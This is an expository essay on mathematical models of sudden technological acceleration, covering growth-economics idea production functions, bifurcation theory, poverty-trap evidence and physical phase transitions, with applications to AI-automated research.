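# Bifurcation and phase-transition models of sudden technological acceleration

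## The argument and the growth models behind it

Bifurcation and phase-transition models of technological acceleration are mathematical models in which better technology helps produce still better technology, and the strength of this feedback determines what kind of growth follows. Progress slows or settles at a steady pace when the feedback is below a critical strength, and accelerates when it is above. Economists use such models to explain the Industrial Revolution, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them to argue that technology could accelerate again once machines take over AI research.

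The argument is easiest to state for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates its model Claude as "leading" 26 percent of its research and development. Both companies are assessing their own systems, and the two figures measure different things. But suppose that the machines' share of research keeps rising slowly.

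Suppose also that each doubling of AI capability makes the next one require 50 percent more research effort, because the easy improvements have already been made. While people do nearly all the research, a doubling might add 10 percent to the effort available. Each doubling then takes over a third longer than the one before (1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.36), and progress slows. Once machines do so much of the work that a doubling adds 70 percent, each doubling takes about an eighth less time than the last (1.5/1.7 ≈ 0.88). Progress switches from slowing to self-accelerating when a doubling adds 50 percent, though nothing visible happens to the machines' share of the work at that point. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a similar condition for an economy with many research sectors: growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops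 together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

Feedback here means that a quantity affects its own rate of change. The level of AI capability is a state variable, a quantity that changes according to the model's own dynamics. The machines' share of research is a control parameter, which the modeller holds fixed or lets drift slowly, and its value determines the kind of behaviour the model shows. This division is a convenience, because in a real company better AI raises the machines' share. Treating the share as a parameter is therefore safe only while it changes slowly compared with everything else, and a success rate that doubles in seven months may not be slow enough.

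A steady state is a value at which a state variable, or its growth rate, stays constant unless disturbed. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Feedback alone is not enough to make the growth rate rise, since savings at fixed interest are also a feedback loop and grow only exponentially.

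### Three things called a discontinuity

People who argue over whether AI progress will be "discontinuous" often have different events in mind.

One is a jump in the level of a technology. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases, measures a jump by the number of years of progress at previous rates that it equals. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that were robustly worth more than a century, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres tall, is an example from the history of tall buildings. The group's *Discontinuous progress in history* adds that the more basic event there seems to be a change in the growth rate, which began with the jump. The new rate did not last, and after that burst of pyramids nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

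A break in the growth rate is a different event, and there may be a current example. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, though Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that some sceptics suspect the cause is Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power. METR says it is confident that faster scaling of training compute is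 not the cause.

Even if METR is right on every count, it has found a trend line that became about twice as steep. A change of regime would alter how the growth rate depends on the level already reached, so that each advance would speed up the next one instead of slowing it down. On a chart, the line would keep bending upward rather than continue straight at a new slope. One year of data on one company's models is hardly enough to distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the right kind of test, which fits both straight and hyperbolic trends and compares how well they predict data held back from the fit. Three of Epoch AI's four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. That sounds more like the arrival of one good technique than the start of a feedback loop, though it does not rule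 out a loop.

Growth can change regime without a jump or a break. If the strength of the feedback drifts slowly through its critical value, yearly growth might run 10.0, 9.6, 9.4, 9.4, 9.6, 10.0 percent. The crossing falls in the flattest stretch of the series, where an observer would notice the least change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the related point that each step of AI self-improvement would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be discontinuous, but if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

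Conversely, a curve can look abrupt without any change of regime. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. On a scale of millennia, the Industrial Revolution then seems sudden, even though the same formula holds before and after it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the essay quotes, expects AI to be another stage of that curve. The essay reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new growth mode, which, according to the essay, should appear as a step in capability or in its rate of change. That definition treats all three events as one, and it would miss a threshold that the system crosses smoothly.

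"Singularity" is a worse word still. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Five of them describe growth:

- accelerating change, where technology grows exponentially or faster;
- self-improving technology;
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems design smarter systems;
- infinite progress in finite time, which few if any writers think plausible;
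- an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow.

The other four are the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and a phase transition. Sandberg uses "phase transition" to mean a shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. This is much looser than the physicist's term, which refers to a sharp change in the collective state of very many interacting parts at a critical value of a control parameter. Sandberg's sense does not even require feedback. In one model under this heading, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly and eventually overtakes it.

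So evidence for a singularity in one of these senses may have no bearing on the others. The inflexion point, for example, is close to the opposite of an intelligence explosion. Sandberg also complains that the word has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity, and therefore to dismiss the subject as unphysical. He thinks such models are useful because they force their makers to state assumptions, and that their predictions may matter less than how the outcome changes when an assumption is changed.

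### The idea production function

Most of the models in dispute are variations on a single equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, and δ sets how productive a researcher is. The exponent λ gives the returns to adding researchers who work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because they duplicate one another's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this duplication the stepping-on-toes effect. He calls the effect behind β fishing out, because researchers find the good ideas first and later ones are harder to find.

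β is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate g:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given research workforce can produce. If β = 0, the level of technology does not affect the growth rate. If β were negative, every advance would raise the growth rate, and technology would grow faster than exponentially even with a fixed workforce.

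Ideas are treated differently because they are nonrival: any number of people can use one at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program, which a million workers can use once somebody has written it, whereas a million workers need a million computers. The economist Paul Romer built a growth theory on this fact in 1990. His model corresponds to β = 0. Economists call it fully endogenous because a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, with no outside push. It also implies that a country or world with more researchers grows permanently faster.

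Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this does not fit the record, because the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had not. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a cleaner case. Jones recounts that chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. If β were 0, growth in chip density would have risen eighteenfold too.

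Jones's alternative sets β above zero. If researchers multiply at rate n, the equation for g implies that the growth rate itself changes according to

dg/dt = g (λn − βg)

Growth speeds up when g is below λn/β, because the bracket is then positive, and slows when g is above it. The growth rate therefore converges to a steady state at g = λn/β. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research but lasts only as long as the research workforce keeps expanding.

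If λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly what Jones infers for the United States economy, and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run. Doubling the number of researchers overnight raises technology growth to 2 percent. Growth then falls back towards 1 percent, but the level of technology ends up about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology growth halves in about 33 years and keeps falling. In Romer's case, the same overnight doubling would permanently double the growth rate.

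The formula also has a threshold at β = 0. With n positive, the steady-state growth rate λn/β rises without limit as β falls towards zero, and there is no steady growth rate once β is zero or negative. In Jones's estimates, β is far above zero for the economy as a whole and much closer to it for Moore's Law (β ≈ 0.2, again with λ = 1).

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, but Jones argues that this is not the steady-state rate. In his account, population growth explains only around 20 percent of growth since 1950, and the rest came from more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, which cannot all keep rising.

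The data identify only the ratio λ/β. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that a constant growth rate despite a rising number of researchers fits Jones's account, but also fits a world in which β and λ are both about zero. In that world, ideas do not get harder to find, and extra researchers stop helping beyond some number, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. Both accounts fit the past, but they predict different effects from automation. If a shortage of researchers limits progress, machine researchers relieve it, but if research has a maximum speed however many take part, they raise growth only up to a ceiling.

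### Five premises

The argument that a feedback loop leads to sudden acceleration requires five premises, and people who reject the conclusion differ on which premise they reject.

1. Progress feeds on itself. This is the least demanding premise, and METR's findings at Anthropic, if they hold up, are direct evidence for it in AI research. On its own it allows a modest boost that fades.

2. The strength of the feedback moves smoothly. Without this premise there would be little to explain. If a company went from no automation to full automation in a week, a sudden speed-up would be a large effect of a large cause, and nobody would need a theory of thresholds.

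3. The dynamics change in kind at a threshold. This is a fact about certain equations, the one for g above among them. Whether research in the world obeys such an equation is a separate matter, and if returns to adding researchers run out completely, the threshold may not exist.

4. The real system will cross the threshold. Here the estimates of λ and β do the work, and they point in different directions. With λ/β at about one third, the economy-wide figure, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would lift long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to a half, and leave it there. For semiconductors alone the ratio is nearer five. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50 percent that improvements in AI software could sustain acceleration by themselves, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for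 chip production. These are considered guesses by people who have worked on the models.

5. The new regime lasts long enough, and moves fast enough, to count as sudden. Crossing a threshold guarantees neither. Take technology that grows by 2 percent a year with a fixed number of researchers, and put β just past the threshold, at −0.1. The growth rate will rise without limit in the equation, but it will need 250 years to double. Faster starting growth shortens the wait: at 100 percent a year, the same β doubles the growth rate in five years. How long the acceleration then runs depends on limits that the equation leaves out. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and he argues that a hyperbola could still be a good model if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point. If the plateau is close, the system could cross the threshold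 and run out of room before anyone noticed a change.

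## Bifurcation: how a small change in a parameter changes the kind of behaviour

The premise that dynamics change in kind at a threshold comes from bifurcation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a system's long-run behaviour depends on its parameters. Take a state variable x whose rate of change depends on x itself and on a control parameter a:

dx/dt = f(x, a)

The steady states are the values of x at which f is zero. A steady state is stable if x returns to it after a small push. This happens when f slopes downward there, because x then falls if it is slightly too high and rises if it is slightly too low. If f slopes upward, the state is unstable and a small push grows. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the steady states as the parameter a passes a critical value.

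Most changes in the parameter *a* leave the kind of behaviour the same. If *f* has a nonzero slope at a steady state, a small change in *a* only shifts that state slightly. Two steady states can merge, or one can lose its stability, only where the slope is zero.

### The saddle-node and its slow passage

The standard example is

dx/dt = a + x²

When a is negative, there is a stable steady state at −√(−a) and an unstable one at +√(−a). With a = −0.01, they lie at −0.1 and 0.1, and x settles at −0.1 from any start below 0.1 but grows without limit from any start above it. As a rises to zero, the two states approach each other and merge at x = 0. When a is positive, there is no steady state, and x grows without limit from every starting point. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, or a fold.

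Just past the threshold, the runaway is very slow. At x = 0 the speed is only a, and x takes π/√a time units to go from far below zero to far above it, which is 31 units at a = 0.01 and 314 at a = 0.0001. It spends nearly all of that time near where the steady states used to be. At a = 0.01, x is between −1 and 1 for 29 of the 31 units.

So a sharp change in the kind of behaviour can look at first like a very slow drift. If x starts at −0.01, it stays there forever when a = −0.0001 but eventually goes to infinity when a = +0.0001. After 100 time units, though, x has only reached 0.002 in the second case, and an observer with noisy measurements might not see any difference.

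A drifting parameter adds a further delay. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) mentions this effect for climate models. If a rises steadily through zero, the time x then takes to reach infinity is about 2.34 divided by the cube root of the drift rate. For a drift of one millionth per time unit, that is 234 time units. Before the threshold, x recovers from small pushes at the rate 2√(−a). This rate falls to zero as a approaches zero, and some early-warning signals are based on this slowing.

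Near almost any point where a stable and an unstable state merge, the equation reduces to the form in this example after rescaling, because the constant and squared terms dominate the other terms. This approximation holds only near the merger, and where x ends up depends on terms that are negligible there.

An unrefereed preprint, *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), models a bifurcation in an idealised measure of AI capability under slowly rising outside pressure. With a squared feedback term, capability reaches infinity at a finite date; adding a cubic term makes growth slow, then fast, then slow again until capability levels off. Both versions have a saddle-node threshold. The variable was originally a temperature in a climate model and is not calibrated to any AI data, so the preprint illustrates what could follow a threshold but is not evidence that AI has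 one.

### Hysteresis

If something stops the runaway, x can move to a second stable state. A convenient example is

dx/dt = a + 3x − x³

For a between −2 and 2, there are two stable steady states with an unstable one between them. If x starts in the lower state and a rises slowly, the lower state merges with the unstable one at a = 2, and x climbs to the only remaining state, at x = 2. Lowering a to 1.9 does not bring x back to the lower state, because the upper state still exists there. The upper state disappears only when a falls to −2, and x then drops to −2.

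This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. Between the two critical values, x depends on its own history as well as on a. A temporary cause can therefore have a lasting effect, which is why the idea has attracted people who design subsidies and development aid. The plain saddle-node does not produce hysteresis, because it has only one fold and no upper state from which to return.

### How a small constant removes a threshold

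Some thresholds exist only because a term is exactly zero. Let x be the number of firms that use a new technique, in suitable units, and suppose that firms learn it only from one another:

dx/dt = ax − x²

Here a is the rate at which use of the technique spreads minus the rate at which firms abandon it, and the squared term represents crowding. If a is negative, the technique dies out, and if a is positive, the number of users settles at x = a. The steady states x = 0 and x = a meet and exchange stability when a is zero, which mathematicians call a transcritical bifurcation. A graph of long-run use against a is flat at zero until a = 0, where it turns a sharp corner and starts to rise.

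Now suppose that a few firms discover the technique independently, at a constant rate h:

dx/dt = h + ax − x²

The stable steady state becomes x = (a + √(a² + 4h))/2, which changes smoothly with a. The other state is negative for every a, so the two never meet.

| a | Long-run x without independent discovery (h = 0) | Long-run x with a little (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
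| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

The bifurcation is replaced by a crossover, a fast but smooth change between two regimes that still looks like a corner on a coarse enough scale. A steady loss of firms instead turns the corner into a jump. With h = −0.01, the technique cannot survive until a reaches 0.2, where the smallest lasting number of users is 0.1.

The saddle-node is more robust, because adding a constant h to a + x² only moves the threshold from a = 0 to a = −h. Real economies nearly always contain some small inflow or outflow that a growth equation leaves out, so a modeller who finds a threshold in the equation needs to check which type it is.

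The semi-endogenous growth equation, dg/dt = g(λn − βg), has two thresholds. If the growth rate of the research workforce, n, passes through zero, the steady states g = 0 and g = λn/β meet and exchange stability, as in the example of the firms. The threshold for explosive growth, at β = 0, is of neither type, because the steady growth rate goes to infinity without meeting another steady state. A small disturbance to growth dies away at the rate λn however close β is to zero, so an observer would not see recovery slow down as β approaches the threshold.

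### Abrupt changes that are not bifurcations

An outside shock moves the state variable x directly and leaves the parameter a unchanged. In the saddle-node example with a = −0.01, a push that takes x from −0.1 to 0.05 fades away, while a push to 0.15 carries x past the unstable state and starts a runaway. The unstable state is a threshold for x, not a critical value of a. The two explanations can overlap, though, because the push needed to start a runaway gets smaller as a approaches zero.

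An S-curve does not require a shock or a parameter change. If the share x of people who use a product follows dx/dt = x(1 − x), the steady states remain at 0 and 1 throughout. The share takes 2.4 time units to rise from 1 to 10 percent, and only another 4.4 to rise from 10 to 90 percent. This looks like a take-off on a chart of users, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so whether people see an acceleration can depend on which quantity is plotted.

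Ashwin and colleagues distinguish bifurcation-induced tipping from tipping caused by noise or by the speed of change. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances eventually push the system out of a state that is still stable. They cite a simple climate model in which noise alone moves the planet between a warm and a cold state, with a characteristic time of about 100,000 years. The timing of such a change is random, and no trend in a parameter would reveal it in advance.

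Tipping caused by speed is the least intuitive. Their example, with the symbols changed, is

dx/dt = (x + s)² − m

where m is positive and fixed, and s rises at a constant rate r. Freeze s at any value, and there are two steady states, always the same distance apart, so no value of s is critical. But the stable state slides downward as s rises, and x has to keep up with it. Writing y = x + s gives

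dy/dt = y² + (r − m)

This is the saddle-node equation again, with r − m in place of a. If s rises at a rate below m, x can follow it at a constant distance, but at any faster rate than m, x falls too far behind and runs away.

By analogy, an economy might absorb a change spread over fifty years but not the same change in five. Analysing a model separately at each fixed value of the machines' share of research could not reveal this. Near a saddle-node, even a slowly drifting parameter eventually changes faster than the system can recover, because the recovery rate goes to zero there.

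### The big push and threshold externalities

Economists were using pairs of steady states to explain poverty decades before the AI debate. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a single factory in a poor country may fail for lack of customers, but that many factories built at the same time would create customers for one another. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny formalised this argument in *Industrialization and the big push* (1989), using several versions of a model, including one with high factory wages.

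In a simple model economy, each sector has 100 workers, and consumers divide their spending equally among the sectors. A person working by hand makes one unit of a good, sells it for 1 and earns 1. A factory needs 20 workers before it produces anything, after which each additional worker makes 2 units. It must pay each worker 1.5 because factory work is unpleasant, and it cannot charge more than 1 per unit without losing its customers to hand producers.

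If only one sector has a factory, spending per sector is 100. The factory sells 100 units, employs 70 people and pays them 105, so it loses 5. If every sector has a factory, each one sells 160 units, employs 100 people and pays them 150, so it makes a profit of 10. Hand production everywhere and factories everywhere are therefore both equilibria. Factories break even when exactly half the sectors have one, and this is the unstable state between the other two.

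The pair of equilibria in this example depends on the high wage. With ordinary wages and the other numbers unchanged, a factory that needs more than 50 workers before production starts loses money, whether it is alone or every sector has one. Profits still spill over between sectors, but there are never two equilibria, because an unprofitable factory makes the other sectors poorer. A factory that pays high wages can raise demand elsewhere even while it loses money. Murphy and colleagues find two other mechanisms that can produce two equilibria: investment that shifts income into the future, when other firms will be selling, and a railway whose fixed cost several industries help to cover.

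An economy can leave the low state through a big push or a bifurcation. A government that gets factories built in more than half the sectors has moved the state variable past the unstable point, and can then withdraw its support. Better technology instead changes a parameter, the number of workers a factory initially requires. If that number falls from 20 to 18, the break-even share of sectors falls from 50 to 22 percent. Below the bifurcation at about 16.7 workers, a lone factory makes a profit, so hand production is no longer an equilibrium and industry spreads without government support. Some models of the Industrial Revolution rely on a steady state disappearing in roughly this way.

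The wage version, however, is static. Its equilibria become steady states only with an added rule for how firms adjust. The starting point decides the outcome if firms respond to current demand, but a change in expectations could be enough to move the economy to another equilibrium if they respond to the demand they expect. Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, in *Poverty Traps* (2026), warn against assuming that poor societies can jump to the better equilibrium by changing expectations, because initial conditions may matter as much or more. They also point out that a small open economy can sell abroad, which weakens the mechanism.

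Costas Azariadis and Allan Drazen proposed another mechanism in 1990, which they called threshold externalities. The return to one person's education depends on how educated everybody else is, and it rises sharply once the average passes a critical level. Below that level few people find study worthwhile, so the average stays low. *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (Karlan, Raswan and Udry, 2026) lists this model among those that allow a relative trap, in which a poor country grows but never catches up. A relative trap is much harder to find in data than outright stagnation.

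### Do poverty traps exist?

In *Do Poverty Traps Exist?*, Kraay and McKenzie (2014) use a textbook model in which richer countries save more to show that feedback between income and growth is not enough to create a trap. Suppose, for illustration, that output is the square root of capital, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and the saving rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent once capital passes a threshold. Capital would settle at 1 with low saving and at 4 with high saving. A threshold between 1 and 4 creates a trap, but a threshold of 0.99 does not, because capital reaches it and then continues to 4.

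The country without a trap might still look trapped. Starting from a capital stock of 0.25, it needs about 92 years to reach the threshold at 0.99, and its output rises by less than 5 percent in total over the second half of that period. This slow growth closely resembles the slow passage near a saddle-node bifurcation, and an economist with fifty years of national accounts could easily mistake it for a trap.

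Kraay and McKenzie studied 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found near-stagnation in a few. Income per person rose from $347 to $396 in Burundi and fell from $2,491 to $2,289 in Nicaragua. But the poorest fifth of countries grew by 2.2 percent a year on average, and the richest fifth by 2.1 percent. Explaining both stagnant cases by a subsistence trap would also require subsistence to cost seven times as much in Nicaragua as in Burundi. The evidence they review indicates that saving rates rise with income, but at such low incomes that no low steady state forms.

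Attempts to calibrate big-push models gave conflicting results. Kraay and McKenzie describe a study by Graham and Temple in which about a quarter of 127 countries were in the lower of two equilibria, and income in the higher one was two to three times as large. In a model by Caucutt and Kumar, small changes in the parameters removed the poverty trap, and where the trap existed, a one-time subsidy worth 5 percent of income ended it. If a subsidy that small were enough in practice, foreign aid should have worked long ago.

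This is good evidence against widespread stagnation since 1960. It is less relevant to relative traps, and the paper explicitly draws no conclusions about development over centuries, the timescale that matters for the Industrial Revolution.

Regional studies come closer to testing for a switch between equilibria. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American investment programme begun in 1933, raised manufacturing employment in its region long after the programme ended. That looks like hysteresis, but Bandiera and colleagues report that losses elsewhere in the country cancelled the gains from clustering industry in the region. They also describe a 2025 study by Garg of more than 4,000 industrial zones in India. The zones raised industrial employment by 60 percent within 15 years. Garg estimates that a zone increased the chance of leaving a low-industry equilibrium by 38 percent, and attributes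 about a third of the employment gain to such switching and the rest to better infrastructure and other ordinary improvements. This split is suggestive rather than conclusive because it depends on a model to calculate equilibria that nobody observed, but few studies attempt such an estimate.

Researchers have much more data on households. In an experiment in Bangladesh, thousands of very poor women received an asset, usually a cow. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues found that households with more than about $504 in assets after the transfer, adjusted for local prices, accumulated more, while those with less slipped back. A plot of assets four years later against starting assets followed the S-shaped curve that two stable states and a threshold would produce.

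Karlan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven similar programmes and did not find it. They then reanalysed the Bangladeshi data and compared five ways of taking logarithms when some households report no assets. The curve crossed the line of no change, giving a threshold, under only one of them. They also found that nearly half the households lived in areas where the price of a cow alone put them above the threshold, so where a household lived did more to determine which side it was on than what it had owned before. When they separated the areas with expensive cows from those with cheap ones, the steep part of the curve disappeared.

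In a May 2026 reply, also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni and colleagues concede that the position of the curve depends on the transformation, but argue that its shape was never decisive. When households differ, an S-curve can appear even if nobody is trapped, because less productive people tend to be poorer. It can also fail to appear when some people are trapped. They rely instead on the comparison with villages that received nothing, in which the gap in growth paths was still widening after eleven years.

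Both sides agree that the average curve is a poor test, which is a problem for most earlier studies because they relied on one. The long-run comparison seems the stronger part of the original case, but it does not show where a threshold lies. Even on the original estimates, the gains from crossing it were small in these villages. David McKenzie notes in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that the upper steady state was about $800 and the lower one about $410, so the women who escaped were still poor.

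A 2025 study by Jee tries to allow for differences between households, combining 27 experiments with nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. According to a summary by Bandiera and colleagues, production had increasing returns in about half of the experiments, and 59 percent of households were below the local threshold. But only 25 percent of all households were trapped, because some of those below the threshold could save enough to cross it, and some would have stayed poor on either side of it. If thresholds vary this much between households, steadily improving conditions in a country would free people from their traps a few at a time, and national income would rise smoothly.

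## Phase transitions in physics and in models of combined inventions

When households cross their thresholds independently, the national total changes smoothly, but it can change sharply if they influence one another strongly enough. A phase transition in physics is a sharp collective change of this kind.

Iron is the standard example. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet that tends to align with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. Temperature is the control parameter. The order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, is the magnetisation, or average alignment of the atoms. It is zero above about 770°C, where as many atoms point one way as the other, and non-zero below that temperature.

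A transition is sharp if the curve of some measurable quantity against temperature is non-analytic there, meaning that it has a jump, a corner or some other point near which no power series can describe it. Only an infinite system can have such a point. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a magnet from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of its atoms. Every term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so a finite number of them always adds up to a smooth curve.

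### A magnet in one equation

In the simplest model, the mean-field magnet, every atom responds to the average alignment m of all the others and not just to its neighbours. If T is the temperature divided by its critical value, an atom in these surroundings has an average alignment of tanh(m/T). The atoms are all alike, so this must equal m itself:

m = tanh(m/T)

The right-hand side starts at zero with slope 1/T and flattens out towards 1. When T is above 1, it stays below m for every positive m, and the only solution is m = 0. When T is below 1, there are three solutions, which at T = 0.9 are 0, 0.525 and −0.525. The non-zero solutions shrink to ±0.17 at T = 0.99 and ±0.055 at T = 0.999, so moving ten times closer to the critical temperature, T = 1, divides the magnetisation by about √10.

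This phase transition is also a bifurcation. Suppose m moves towards the value its surroundings favour, so that dm/dt = tanh(m/T) − m. Above T = 1, m = 0 is a stable steady state. Below T = 1, it is unstable and two new stable states branch off, one on each side, which is called a pitchfork bifurcation. Bifurcations in general need only one variable. The magnet has many atoms, but its equation represents them approximately, by replacing a fluctuating average with its expected value.

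With a finite number of atoms N, fluctuations round off the corner. At T = 1, where the equation gives zero, the typical size of m is about 0.9 divided by the fourth root of N, which is 0.29 for a hundred atoms and less than a millionth for 10²⁴. The rounding extends over a temperature range of roughly 1/√N of the critical temperature. If industries influenced one another as these atoms do, the transition in an economy of 400 industries would be spread over about 5 percent of the critical value.

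### Jumps, corners and crossovers

The magnetisation in this example falls gradually to zero as T rises to 1, so physicists call the transition continuous. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature.

An outside magnetic field h changes the equation to m = tanh((m + h)/T) and gives the same magnet a first-order transition. At T = 0.9, the equilibrium magnetisation jumps from −0.525 to 0.525 as h rises through zero. But the state with negative m remains a steady state until h reaches about 0.0215, where it vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation. Between h = 0 and h = 0.0215, the magnet can stay in that state until a large enough fluctuation dislodges it, much as very pure water can stay liquid below freezing.

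A first-order phase transition and its associated bifurcation occur at different values of the control parameter. Physicists locate the transition by comparing the free energies of the two states, but most growth models have no equivalent of free energy.

A constant magnetic field turns the continuous transition into a smooth crossover. With h = 0.01, the magnetization m rises from 0.05 at temperature T = 1.2 to 0.3 at T = 1 and 0.56 at T = 0.9, and the curve of m against T has no corner, even for an infinite magnet. Independent discovery removed the threshold in the spread of a technique in the same way. Water behaves similarly at very high pressure, where it changes from a dense fluid to a thin one as it heats, without boiling.

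Continuous transitions also show universality. Near the critical temperature, the mean-field magnetisation varies as the distance from that temperature raised to the power 1/2. In many real three-dimensional magnets the exponent is close to 0.33, and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes at the critical point with nearly the same exponent. Near the critical point, atoms are correlated over such long distances that most details of their interactions don't affect the exponent, which depends only on features such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Universality is one reason physicists are comfortable with very simple models. It also provides a test, because a proposed continuous transition should have measurable exponents.

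### Do kettles have phase transitions?

The philosopher Craig Callender pointed out in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001) that if a phase transition is defined as a non-analytic point, water boiling in a real kettle does not undergo one, because the kettle contains a finite number of molecules and finite systems have no such points. Callender would give up the definition because he thinks it treats an idealisation of thermodynamics as a fact about matter.

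Jeremy Butterfield, in *Less is Different* (2011), keeps the infinite limit but makes it less mysterious. As a system grows, its curve approaches the sharp curve of the infinite limit, so a big enough finite system shows the new behaviour to any accuracy an observer could check. Robert Batterman disagrees with such deflationary accounts and holds that physicists cannot explain universality without the infinite limit.

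Butterfield's account seems the most useful for models of technology because it suggests a practical test: running the model at several sizes to see whether the change becomes sharper as the number of parts grows.

### Transitions without temperature

Percolation is a phase transition that does not involve energy or heat. Each site on a large square grid is open at random with probability p. When p is below about 0.593, the open sites form only small, separate clusters, but above that threshold one cluster stretches across the grid. The order parameter is the share of sites in that cluster.

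The mathematics is simpler in a random network, where any two nodes may be linked. If each node has c links on average, the share S of nodes in the largest cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

because a node is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In the infinite limit S is zero until c reaches 1. It is 18 percent at c = 1.1, 58 percent at c = 1.5 and 80 percent at c = 2.

The same equation describes a branching process. Suppose that each idea prompts a random number of further ideas, Poisson-distributed with mean c. Then S is the probability that the chain started by one idea never ends. When c is below 1, every chain dies out, after an average of 10 ideas at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. At c = 1.1, 18 percent of chains continue forever and the rest die out, so one chain dying out is weak evidence that c is below the threshold.

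*Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) describes how the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used random networks to think about the first living systems. In these networks, the nodes are types of molecule and the links are reactions. Once there is more than one reaction for every two types (the threshold c = 1), a large share of the types belongs to one connected network. Such a network can contain autocatalytic sets, which are groups of molecules that help produce one another. Kauffman and others later extended this idea to goods and inventions.

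### Goods that produce goods

Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, start from a list of every possible product and a random set of rules. Under each rule, two existing products can yield a third, as a hammer and a block of iron yield sheet metal. The economy begins with a random selection of products and repeatedly makes whatever the rules allow until nothing new is possible.

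Suppose that each product has on average five pairs of others that can produce it, and let x₀ be the share of possible products that exist at the start. A missing product stays missing only if none of its pairs is complete, so for a very long list the final share x satisfies

x = 1 − (1 − x₀) e^(−5x²)

When 5 percent of products exist at the start, the process stops at 8 percent, but when 6 percent exist, it ends with almost all of them. The second economy grows slowly at first, with 13 percent of products after ten rounds and 31 percent after 18, and then reaches 98 percent in four more rounds.

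The critical starting share is about 5.5 percent. This is another saddle-node bifurcation, and the ten slow rounds occur because the starting share is just beyond it. The final share jumps only if rules are plentiful. With fewer than two productive pairs per product, it rises smoothly with x₀. Hanel and colleagues compare the density of rules to the temperature in van der Waals' model of a gas, where the difference between liquid and vapour also disappears at a critical temperature.

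Of the innovation models discussed here, this one comes closest to a literal first-order transition. It has many interacting parts and an order parameter (the final number of products) that jumps in the infinite limit. The later *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007) extends the model to collapse, in which diversity breaks down once a critical number of products has been removed.

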